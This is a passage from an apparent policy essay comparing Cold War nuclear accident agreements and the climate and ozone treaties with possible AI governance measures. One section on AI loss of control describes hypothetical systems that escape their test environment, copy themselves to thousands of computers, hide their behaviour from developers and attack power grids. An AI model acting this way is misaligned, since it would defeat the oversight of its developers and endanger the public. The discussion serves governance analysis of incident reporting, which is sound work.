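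Nobody can show that the hotline prevented a war, and Miller thinks that Kosygin's threat briefly made the 1967 crisis worse. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, found that Moscow used the line for much more than its creators had intended. Miller also cites their finding that the hotline's speed led leaders to overlook an important meeting between diplomats, because news of it travelled more slowly. Still, both governments valued the line enough to keep it open for decades and to replace its technology three times.

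### Accidents with one's own weapons

By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads that could be lost, stolen or set off by mistake. In 1966, an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs broke up over Palomares in Spain, and the bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over farmland.

No single accident led directly to the 1971 agreement on accidental nuclear war. It came from working groups that met alongside the talks on limiting nuclear arsenals, according to U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. Each government promised to:

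- maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and improve them "as it deems necessary";
- tell the other at once about an accident that might detonate a warhead and risk war, and try to make the warhead harmless;
- tell the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if someone seemed to be interfering with those systems, when this could risk war;
- give notice of any missile launch that would leave its own territory in the other's direction.

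The agreement did not provide for inspections, and each side judged for itself whether its safeguards were good enough, so they gave up almost no secrecy. During the same talks, the Soviet delegation suggested that the two powers also act together against any third country that tried to provoke a nuclear war. American officials were willing to cooperate on accidents, but they took this as a proposal to side with Moscow against China and refused.

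Most of what the two governments told each other under the 1971 agreement never became public, so its record is hard to judge. In October 1986, an explosion crippled a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda, and Moscow told Washington promptly. That April, it had said nothing about the Chernobyl reactor disaster until Swedish instruments picked up the fallout. The agreement may have encouraged Moscow to report the submarine accident, but embarrassment over Chernobyl probably did too.

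### Rules for ships that follow each other

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warship crews regularly shadowed each other and tried to intimidate one another. In May 1967, Soviet destroyers scraped the American destroyer *Walker* on two consecutive days. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

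The rules required ships to use recognised signals when manoeuvring near one another, and surveillance ships to keep a safe distance. They barred each side from simulating attacks on the other's ships, shining lights at their bridges or performing aerobatics over them. Each navy would normally give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. The navies would report incidents through naval attachés and meet every year to discuss them. In 1973 the two sides added a ban on simulated attacks on civilian ships.

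The first annual review went well partly because the Soviet delegation's leader, Admiral Alekseyev, decided over breakfast that his American counterpart, Admiral Weinel, was honest. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) explains that this trust rested on a deception but helped produce a frank discussion. The foundation reports that the number of incidents dropped substantially in the agreement's first decade.

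John Lehman, the American navy secretary, said in 1985 that the number of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s." At the time, he was trying to build a 600-ship navy to fight the Soviet Union close to its own coasts. His support for both the agreement and the larger fleet shows how little one depended on the other.

The drop in incidents may not be due to the rules alone, since relations between the superpowers improved in the early 1970s. But the annual meetings continued when relations worsened. The agreement covered only the high seas. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own and the Americans said they had a right to cross. The navies could agree on how to behave only in waters where each accepted the other's right to be.

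The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) records that American and Russian officers were still holding the annual review of the Incidents at Sea agreement in July 2019. The agreement had not ended dangerous behaviour. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Russian aircraft flew very close to the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic in April 2016, and a Russian deputy foreign minister later mentioned the agreement as one the two countries could update.

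### Offices for routine notices

In 1985, the negotiation expert William Ury proposed a joint centre where American and Soviet staff would manage crises together. The superpowers agreed in 1987 to a more modest arrangement, in which each capital would have its own Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, connected to the other by satellite. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the initiative grew out of consultations with Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, and Reagan and Gorbachev took it up at their 1985 summit.

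The centres' staff sent and received the notices that other agreements required, such as warnings of missile tests, and met at least once a year. The centres were set up for this narrow cooperation, not to manage crises. When the superpowers later agreed to limit or destroy missiles, they used the same centres to help carry out those agreements by announcing inspections and exchanging data.

Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009) explains that agreements before 1988 required notice of only some long-range missile launches. The 1971 rule, for example, did not cover tests that stayed within Soviet territory. The 1988 agreement required each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the date, launch area and impact area.

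Launch warnings help only if they reach the radar crews. In January 1995, Norway launched a scientific rocket that Russian radar operators mistook for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had warned Russia in advance, but the warning had not reached the radar crews. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to open a joint centre for sharing early-warning data, but the centre never opened.

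The launch agreement has outlasted New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals, which expired in February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). A month later, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told a state news agency that the launch notices were still working (РИА Новости, 2026, *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает, заявил Рябков*).

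Russia is less willing to accept wider rules. Шульга, in *США, Україна та ще 39 країн закликали заздалегідь інформувати про пуски*, reports that the United States, Ukraine and 39 other countries called for advance notice of ballistic missile launches. The Russian foreign ministry rejected the call in August 2026 and said it was not addressed to Russia (Ведомости, *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026). Шульга also reports that Russia tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile at least 13 times between 2017 and 2019 without notice. The 1988 agreement covers only ballistic missiles, so a new kind of weapon can fall outside it.

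### Whether the competition slowed

The table lists the agreements alongside the size of the American and Soviet arsenals. The American warhead figures come from the Defense Department, and the Soviet ones are estimates that Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The missile figures are based on the annual counts of the International Institute for Strategic Studies and cover only land-based intercontinental missiles. All the figures are approximate.

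| Year | Agreement | US warheads | Soviet warheads | US missiles | Soviet missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline | 28,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 100 |
| 1967 | None | 31,000 | 8,000 | 1,050 | 550 |
| 1971 | Accidental war | 26,000 | 13,000 | 1,050 | 1,500 |
| 1972 | Incidents at sea | 27,000 | 14,000 | 1,050 | 1,500 |
| 1980 | None | 24,000 | 30,000 | 1,050 | 1,400 |
| 1986 | None | 23,000 | 40,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 |

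The Soviet stockpile grew by about 1,100 warheads a year between 1963 and 1971, and by about 1,800 a year between 1971 and 1986. The accident agreements therefore did not visibly slow its growth.

The American stockpile shrank after 1967, but this is weak evidence of restraint because the armed forces were retiring thousands of older short-range and air-defence warheads while adding warheads to the missiles that could reach the Soviet Union. Missile counts are also misleading. They levelled off, partly because a 1972 agreement froze them, but both countries began putting several warheads on a single missile, the United States in 1970 and the Soviet Union a few years later.

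The Soviet stockpile started to fall after 1986, and Russia now has about 4,300 warheads, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. The Risk Reduction Centers and launch notices came just after the decline began, so they cannot have started it. Gorbachev's wish to end the competition, treaties that limited weapons and the collapse of the Soviet Union explain the decline much better.

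According to FAS, the Incidents at Sea Agreement did not directly affect the size, weaponry or structure of either side's forces. This was part of its appeal. It seems unlikely that such agreements helped the arms race by making governments feel safer and giving them less reason to stop. The Soviet stockpile was already growing quickly before 1971, and collisions between Soviet and American destroyers would probably not have led Moscow to build fewer weapons.

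### Locks for an enemy's warheads

Each superpower also had an interest in the safety of the other's weapons. In 1962, Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied soldiers guarded some of them. These electronic locks stop anyone from arming a warhead without the right code. That December, John McNaughton, a senior Defense Department lawyer, described American safeguards in a public speech, apparently hoping that Soviet officials would copy them. The United States would benefit if they did, because a Soviet officer who launched a missile without permission would probably aim it at America or its allies.

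Washington did not share everything with its rivals. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examined American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises its finding that what the two sides could share depended largely on the complexity of the technology and the trust between them. McNaughton could explain the idea of a coded lock in a speech, but a lock that a skilled thief cannot bypass is harder to make because engineers must build it deep inside the warhead. An American helping to install one would have to see the rival's design and might have to reveal part of an American one.

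Grieco's formula, in which k measures how much a state cares about relative gains, shows why this matters. Suppose that a safer Soviet arsenal is worth 10 units to each side, and that knowing about locks also lets the Soviet Union spread its weapons more widely, which is worth another 5 to it. The United States values sharing the idea at 10 − 5k, so it shares if k is below 2. Now suppose that full technical help would also teach the Soviet Union something about warhead design worth 35 units. The United States values helping at 10 − 40k, so it refuses if k is above 0.25, even though the danger of an accident is the same in both cases.

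American conduct after the Cold War fits this pattern. In the 1990s, the United States gave Russia equipment to protect warheads during transport, when Russia was weak and willing to let American experts visit. Chinese weapons scientists were interested in the locks, but the Clinton administration decided not to share them. Accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs soon ended most contact between the two countries' laboratories. After 2001, Washington paid for fences, detectors and training to protect Pakistan's weapons but withheld the locks. Some Pakistani officials did not want them anyway, because they feared the Americans would hide a switch inside that could disable the weapons.

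Contact between experts may allow more complex sharing later, but it is easily lost. Ten years ago, China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security near Beijing. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation there. Experts from both countries met there unofficially in July 2026.

### What the successes had in common

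None of the five agreements required either side to give up a weapon or a plan, and all of them applied equally to both sides. Encounters at sea were a repeated game that neither navy could win permanently. An American captain who kept his distance from a Soviet ship could expect the same courtesy, and could retaliate the next day if he didn't get it.

| Agreement | Event that prompted it | Who carried it out |
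|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Cuban Missile Crisis | National leaders |
| Accidental war, 1971 | No single event | Governments, mainly through the hotline |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Collisions and threatening manoeuvres in the 1960s | Naval officers |
| Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | No single event | Permanent staff |
| Launch notices, 1988 | No single event | Staff of the centres |

A recent scare clearly helped produce the hotline, which was proposed unsuccessfully in 1958 but agreed less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Such a scare was not essential, since three of the agreements had no obvious trigger. Nor does a scare guarantee speed. The United States and the Soviet Union took four years to get from the first proposal on naval incidents to an agreement. American officials suggested a hotline with China in 1971, but it was not set up until 1998.

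Professional channels mattered most for the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Naval officers shared a practical interest in avoiding collisions, and they could discuss it without bringing in Vietnam or Afghanistan. In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones also credited the agreement's simplicity and lack of publicity for its success. Neither government had much to gain from blaming the other at a meeting that newspapers ignored. Leaders used the hotline for threats as well as reassurance, perhaps partly because a message from a president is always political.

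### Talks that did not stop collisions

The United States and China have tried something similar with less success. In 1994, Chinese fighters confronted American carrier aircraft tracking a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea. In January 1998, the two defence ministries signed an agreement to consult each other on maritime safety (FAS). It provided for regular meetings between officers but set no rules for how ships and aircraft should behave.

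In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. In the first hours, the American ambassador had trouble getting Chinese officials to answer his calls. In 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, the *Impeccable*. The two countries agreed in 2014 on voluntary rules for encounters at sea, and in 2015 on similar rules for aircraft. But the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky interceptions of American aircraft between the autumn of 2021 and the autumn of 2023, more than in the entire previous decade.

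China has also cancelled the talks as a penalty. It did so in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the talks resumed only in 2024. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

The talks between the United States and China seem to meet most of the conditions of the successful Cold War agreements. They followed a dangerous encounter, relied on military officers and did not limit anyone's weapons. Yet China never accepted that the talks were neutral. American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, while Chinese ones rarely do the same near California, so rules that make surveillance safer benefit the United States more. If the risk of a collision discourages American patrols, Beijing has a reason to preserve some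 of that risk. The Soviet navy, by contrast, sailed all over the world and needed protection as much as the American navy did.

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that a formal agreement modeled on the U.S.-Soviet one would fail because it would not apply to the Chinese coastguard ships, fishing boats and small cargo ships that often confront foreign vessels. International rules for avoiding collisions also already exist. The article also claims that China cannot be trusted to keep its promises, but this reason is weaker, since Soviet leaders were not known for keeping theirs.

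### Copying the agreements for AI

Most AI proposals based on these agreements would require little of states. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop report, considers hotlines, incident reports, joint tests and ways of marking AI-generated material. It notes that states are often reluctant to reveal their capabilities, and even more reluctant to limit them without a guarantee that their rivals will do the same. But it adds that safety research is partly separate from performance research, so companies can publish some of the first without the second.

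The Incidents at Sea Agreement is the easiest to adapt. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) proposed an agreement on military systems that operate without direct human control. For example, two navies could agree on how an uncrewed ship should signal, how close it may come to a crewed one and who is responsible after a collision. As in 1972, both sides can see the ship and want to avoid a fight, and officers can discuss a specific event at the next meeting. Such an agreement would reduce the chance that a faulty drone started a war, but would do nothing about a dangerous system inside a laboratory. It could also fail as the US–China maritime talks did, if one side thought that safer drones mainly helped the other to patrol its coast.

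The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* prefers a scientific precedent, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which the superpowers helped to found in 1972 and whose researchers studied problems that both blocs shared. Because the institute did only non-secret research, espionage never became a serious problem. The article suggests a similar joint institute for AI safety, or at least matching research grants and yearly conferences. Open research would give away few secrets, but, as with earlier proposals to share safety methods, it would not make a laboratory in a hurry use the results.

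Drawing on the warhead locks, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that procedures for managing risk and reporting incidents may be a safer place to start than technical help, which could also make Chinese AI more capable. It adds that experts should begin talking now, because later cooperation can depend on earlier contact, as it did with the locks.

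McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly recommends starting with reciprocal steps that reduce risk. He also notes that governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build most advanced AI and have a financial stake in the rules. A government can report only the AI accidents it learns about, so an international agreement on reporting would need domestic laws that require companies to tell their governments first.

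The closest model for loss of control is the 1971 agreement, because it dealt with accidents involving a state's own weapons. An AI version would require a government to warn its rival if one of its own systems escaped control, and to try to stop that system. If an escaped American system attacked Chinese power stations, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Washington could call promptly to explain what had happened and tell Chinese engineers how to block the system. The AI incident channel that Washington announced after talks with Beijing in September 2026 could carry such warnings.

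A nuclear accident, however, is usually visible to outsiders. The villagers of Palomares saw the bomber fall, and Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl although Moscow had kept quiet. A government that expects its rival to find out anyway loses little by admitting an accident. With AI, the developer may be the only one who can see that something has gone wrong, and even the developer could miss it if the system hides its behaviour. Each report would then voluntarily disclose a failure the rival might not have discovered, and it would also reveal something about how capable the system was.

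Visibility also made explanations easier to believe. A single unexpected missile is probably an accident, because nobody would start a nuclear war with one missile. But an intrusion into a power grid looks much the same whether an AI system escaped or an intelligence agency sent it. Because a government could blame a runaway system for an attack it had ordered, other states might not believe a government that had really lost control.

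The other difficulty is that a warhead accident has limits. The search for the fourth Palomares bomb took about 80 days, but the bomb stayed on the seabed. An escaped AI system could copy itself to thousands of computers while officials were deciding whether to call. The 1971 promise to make a lost warhead harmless depended on the owner knowing how, and the owner of an AI system would not know how after a serious loss of control.

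Governments could deal with part of this by reporting earlier and smaller events. The 1971 agreement already required a warning about unidentified objects before anyone knew whether they were missiles. An AI agreement could list events such as a system breaking out of its test environment, copying itself without permission or entering computers it had no authority to use. Both sides would have to accept many false alarms, and each would need a way to check that the other was not withholding reports. Outside inspectors in the laboratories might provide this check, but they would expose far more than the 1971 telegrams did, which would bring back the concern about relative gains that the Cold War agreements had avoided.

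## Climate change and the ozone layer

The superpowers gave up very little in their accident agreements, but governments must give up more to slow climate change. Carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas warms the whole planet wherever the fuel is burned. Every country therefore benefits when one of them cuts its emissions, but only that country pays, and its factories may lose customers to foreign competitors that make no cuts. Climate change is a self-generated risk, like loss of control over AI, and most governments have acknowledged it for more than thirty years. This makes it a good test of whether a shared danger can overcome worry about competitors.

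### The American record

In 1992, the United States joined the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, whose members agreed to avoid dangerous warming but accepted no binding limits on emissions. Negotiators planned to add limits for rich countries at a conference in Kyoto in December 1997. That July, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel that opposed signing such a treaty.

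In *S. Res. 98* (1997), the U.S. Senate objected that the proposed climate treaty exempted 129 developing countries, including China, India and Brazil. It expected these countries' emissions to overtake those of rich countries as early as 2015. It also feared job losses, "trade disadvantages" and higher energy costs at home.

Byrd accepted that the danger was real. In his speech on the Senate floor (reproduced on govinfo), he complained that the treaty would hurt American industry while failing to address "a looming threat to the global environment". He sounds like the state in Grieco's formula that rejects an agreement because its partner would gain more. But the senators required both that developing countries accept limits in the same period and that the treaty not seriously harm the American economy. Even if China had accepted limits, the Senate could have rejected the treaty on economic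 grounds, so the resolution does not show that China was the main obstacle.

President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it. In March 2001, George W. Bush told senators that he opposed it because it exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy. The treaty took effect in 2005 without the United States.

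The next attempt began in 2014, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, the leaders of the two largest emitters, jointly announced national targets. A year later, almost every country adopted the Paris Agreement. Under it, each government writes its own pledge and revises it every five years, and there is no penalty for missing a target. American negotiators wanted it this way because they knew the Senate would not approve binding limits. On the last day of the talks, they objected to a sentence saying that rich countries "shall" lead in cutting emissions, and accepted it only after the organisers changed "shall" to "should".

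Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, saying it was "less about the climate and more about other countries gaining a financial advantage". The withdrawal took effect in 2020, the country rejoined under Joe Biden in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month, he also ordered the government to leave the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change.

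Trump's complaint is about relative gains, but China's conduct cannot explain why the United States left the Paris Agreement, rejoined it and withdrew again. Chinese emissions were higher when Biden rejoined than when Trump first announced that he would leave, but a different party held the White House. Trump has also called climate change a hoax, so his withdrawals are weak evidence of how leaders who believe in the danger would act. The decisions of 1997 and 2001 are better evidence, since Byrd and Bush both accepted that warming was a problem.

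### Emissions and diplomacy in 2026

Voluntary pledges brought nearly every country into the Paris Agreement, but they have not cut emissions fast enough. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil fuel emissions will fall by 0.4 per cent this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The fall is uncertain, because the projected range runs from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent, according to Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026). The war in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies, probably explains part of the projected fall. But deforestation and peat fires push total carbon dioxide emissions up, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

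| | Projected change in fossil emissions, 2026 |
|---|---|
| China | −0.9% |
| United States | −1.3% |
| European Union | −1.5% |
| India | +4.4% |
| World | −0.4% |

The United States is cutting emissions faster than China in the year it left the Paris Agreement, mainly because US coal use is falling after an unusual rise in 2025. Membership in a voluntary agreement is therefore a poor guide to a country's emissions in any one year.

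dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) summarises a UN estimate of how far the pledges fall short. To bring warming back to 1.5 °C by the end of the century, the world would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 18 per cent between 2025 and 2030, and by 45 per cent by 2035. If governments carried out everything they plan, emissions would fall by at most 8 and 15 per cent.

Governments met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 for the longest climate conference so far. Turkey and Australia, which ran the talks, proposed an "Antalya pact" that acknowledged warming would pass 1.5 °C but did not mention fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to warming rejected the pact.

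The pact failed partly because some governments thought it too weak. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the collapse on the European Union's threat to walk out, and say that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak promises of funding. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. In separate talks on cutting emissions, Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft decision, which also failed (Down To Earth, *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues*, 2026).

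States continued to cooperate on less contentious matters. Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* lists agreements on carbon markets and a fund for adapting to warming, among others. About 80 countries also endorsed a voluntary goal for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the energy consumers use by 2035. The shared risk of climate change has thus overridden competition only weakly. States cooperate widely when they have to give up little, and they set their own limits on emissions.

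### The free-rider explanation

Economists usually explain this record by free-riding, which means benefiting from other countries' efforts without contributing. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage, spread evenly over the world's people. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so it suffers about $8 of the damage. An American government that cared only about its own citizens would spend up to $8 to avoid emitting the tonne, although the world would benefit from spending up to $200.

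Scott Barrett showed in 1994 that a treaty may fail to curb emissions, because a country can gain more by staying outside and letting the members make the cuts. Stable treaties therefore tend to be small when the potential gains from cooperation are large. In 2015 William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" as a remedy. Its members would adopt a common carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from countries outside the club.

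A greater danger does not necessarily make countries cooperate more. In *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) modelled a climate that might suddenly pass a tipping point, and found that the threat increased free-riding, raised emissions and shrank the group of cooperating countries. A greater danger makes other countries' emissions cuts more valuable, and a country benefits from those cuts whether or not it joins the agreement. Barrett's work on thresholds suggests that the result might differ if governments knew exactly where the tipping point was.

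The theory also predicts that if governments consider only the damage to their own people, a country with ten times the population should set a carbon price ten times as high, other things being equal. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, looked for this pattern in carbon prices from 2020. They allowed for differences in income, expected climate damage and other factors, and found no effect of population. Sweden, for example, would suffer about 26 cents of the same $200 of damage per tonne, but its carbon tax is well over $100.

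The test is limited because many countries restrict emissions with subsidies and regulations that a carbon price does not measure, and because members of the European Union set part of their policy together. It also tests only whether governments ignore damage abroad, and a government that cares about foreigners might still fear for its exporters. Sweden itself charged its industry a lower carbon tax than its households for many years to protect companies that competed abroad.

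### Winners and losers at home

Some political scientists think the main conflict over climate policy is within countries. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with officials, and concluded that the evidence for the theory of free-riding was weak compared with its influence. They argue that governments adopt climate policies whatever other countries do, with or without a treaty to prevent free-riding. They think policy depends mainly on which domestic groups win, since a carbon price hurts coal companies and helps makers of wind turbines.

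The European Union's behaviour fits this account. It opened its carbon market in 2005, four years after Bush rejected Kyoto. A government worried only about free-riders would have waited. Voters do not seem to demand strict reciprocity either. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2013), Tingley and Tomz surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little enthusiasm for cutting fossil fuel use only if others did the same. They found more support for economic sanctions against countries that polluted. The political scientist Justin Melnick finds that countries' climate efforts tend to rise together, whereas a pure free-rider would do less when others did more. He suggests that governments learn from one another's green policies.

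*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) describes climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause warming, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that warming threatens, such as seaside property. Each group's political power grows with the value of what it owns. The five largest private oil companies were spending more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying. The theory also explains Saudi Arabia's tactics better than free-riding does. A free-rider wants others to cut emissions, but Saudi Arabia tries to stop anyone from doing so because it sells oil.

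Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) argue in *Comment* that Aklin and Mildenberger tested the wrong predictions. Standard models of free-riding do not imply that countries will copy each other's policies or do nothing without a treaty. In the example above, the United States would still spend up to $8 a tonne on its own. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) reply in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that evidence of free-riding is still missing. The population test partly meets Kennard and Schnakenberg's objection, because Schmidt and colleagues derived their prediction from the standard model.

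The domestic explanation seems stronger, at least for the United States. It explains why policy changes with elections, and it accounts for the position of Byrd, who represented the coal-mining state of West Virginia. Schmidt and colleagues also cite a survey of experts involved in the UN's climate work, who ranked opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle and free-riding well below it.

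But the two explanations overlap. A steel company that would lose money from a carbon price has reason to warn that China will take its customers, and it may be right. Competition with other countries lets domestic opponents present their case as one about the national interest. If competition matters mainly in this way, domestic groups often kept countries from acting on the common danger, and the failure to limit emissions is weaker evidence about rivalry between states than it first appears.

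### What carbon prices cost companies

The fear of losing business abroad has been larger than the measured losses. *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system* (Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans, 2022) compared installations and companies covered by the EU's carbon market with similar ones outside it, before and after it opened. The market cut carbon emissions by about 10 per cent between 2005 and 2012. It had no significant effect on profits or jobs, and the companies' revenues rose by about 15 per cent relative to the others. The OECD version of the paper concludes that worries about competitiveness had been "vastly overplayed".

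This was an easy test, though, because companies got most of their permits free in those years and the price of a permit fell almost to zero in 2007. A stricter policy may cost more. The economist Michael Greenstone estimated in 2002 that American counties under strict clean-air rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, compared with other counties. Some of those jobs probably moved to counties with looser rules, which is what governments fear will happen between countries.

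The European Union has responded with a carbon border charge. An importer of steel, cement, aluminium or certain other goods must pay roughly what a European producer would have paid for the emissions, less any carbon price already paid abroad. Making a tonne of steel in a coal-fired furnace releases about two tonnes of carbon dioxide. At €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the European steelmaker and the importer would each pay about €150. The EU introduced the charge in January 2026 and will phase it in until 2034 as it withdraws free permits from its own factories.

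Grieco's formula illustrates the effect of a border charge. Suppose a carbon price is worth 5 units to the country that adopts it and 25 to a competitor, which benefits from a cooler climate and also wins some customers. If k, the weight on relative gains, is 0.5, the first country values the policy at 5 − (0.5 × 20) = −5 and rejects it. If a border charge cuts the competitor's gain to 11, the value rises to 5 − (0.5 × 6) = 2 and the country adopts the policy, even though the climate danger is the same.

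But the charge does not protect European companies when they sell outside Europe, and other countries resent it. According to Chatterjee and Kung, developing countries complained again in Antalya that it is a unilateral trade measure. Colgan and colleagues see such charges as an early sign of growing conflict over trade. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) conclude that linking trade to climate policy produces, at best, a coordination game, where the result depends on what each country expects the others to do. Trade pressure can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a trust dilemma, but states still have to find a way to act together.

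### When rivalry cut emissions

Competition between states has also helped the climate. China subsidised solar panels and batteries partly because it wanted to dominate new industries and import less oil. Its factories now make more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels, and the prices of both panels and batteries have fallen by about 90 per cent since 2010. The United States and Europe responded with subsidies for their own manufacturers.

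The Global Carbon Project finds that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand. About half of the emissions these technologies avoid are in China. In Antalya, China signed a renewable energy memorandum with Turkey worth about $15 billion, according to Daily Sabah. China is pursuing its own advantage, and other countries get cheaper ways to cut emissions.

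The rivalry also has drawbacks. The United States has imposed tariffs on Chinese solar panels since 2012 and set a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024, which makes clean technology more expensive for Americans. China still produces 32 per cent of the world's fossil emissions, because its new solar farms have mostly met extra demand instead of replacing coal plants. Still, rivalry has probably done more than the Paris pledges to make clean energy cheap, because a better solar panel both earns money and reduces the danger from climate change.

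### How the ozone treaty succeeded

Governments did much better at protecting the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. They soon agreed to stop almost completely. Every country eventually joined the treaty, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls.

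Costs explain much of the difference. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared American estimates for the two treaties, shown in the table in billions of dollars.

| Treaty | Cost to the United States | Benefit to the United States | Benefit if it acted alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 21 | 3,575 | 1,363 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 325 | 12 | 0 |

Most of the benefit from the Montreal Protocol came from preventing skin cancers. The treaty was cheap enough for the United States to be worth carrying out even if no other country had joined. Later research has found more damage from climate change than the Kyoto estimate assumed, so the gap in the table is probably too large, but the United States still faced very different incentives under the two treaties.

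Companies could also replace CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had worked on substitutes and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Some European officials suspected that the United States wanted controls because its companies were ahead on substitutes. They may have been partly right, but in this case the American companies' hope of gaining an advantage over foreign rivals worked in the treaty's favour. Coal and oil had no comparable substitute in 1997.

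Trade measures discouraged countries and companies from staying outside the Montreal Protocol. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later to stop buying products that contained them. A company therefore could not move its factory to a non-member country and keep selling to its old customers. Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these rules helped to make joining worthwhile for each country once enough others had joined. From 1990, a fund also paid developing countries for the cost of replacing CFCs, and China and India joined soon afterwards.

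The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, much as Kyoto later exempted them from emissions limits. The US Senate accepted this concession and approved the treaty 83–0 in 1988. The concession was tolerable when the treaty cost little to carry out, the delay had an end date, and trade rules kept factories from moving to those countries.

Scientific agreement helped protect the ozone layer, but it came partly after governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Researchers had not yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The decisive measurements came from flights over Antarctica that same season, and governments tightened the treaty once they had the results. Climate scientists have agreed for decades that people are warming the planet, but governments have done much less about it.

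A more recent vote distinguishes the effect of the danger from the effect of the cost of preventing it. In 2016, governments extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. American chemical companies made the next substitutes, and the treaty would eventually bar trade in HFCs with countries that did not join the amendment. The US Senate approved it 69–27 in 2022. Senators who would not have approved binding limits on carbon dioxide accepted a binding limit on another greenhouse gas when it also helped American companies compete.

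### From climate and ozone to AI

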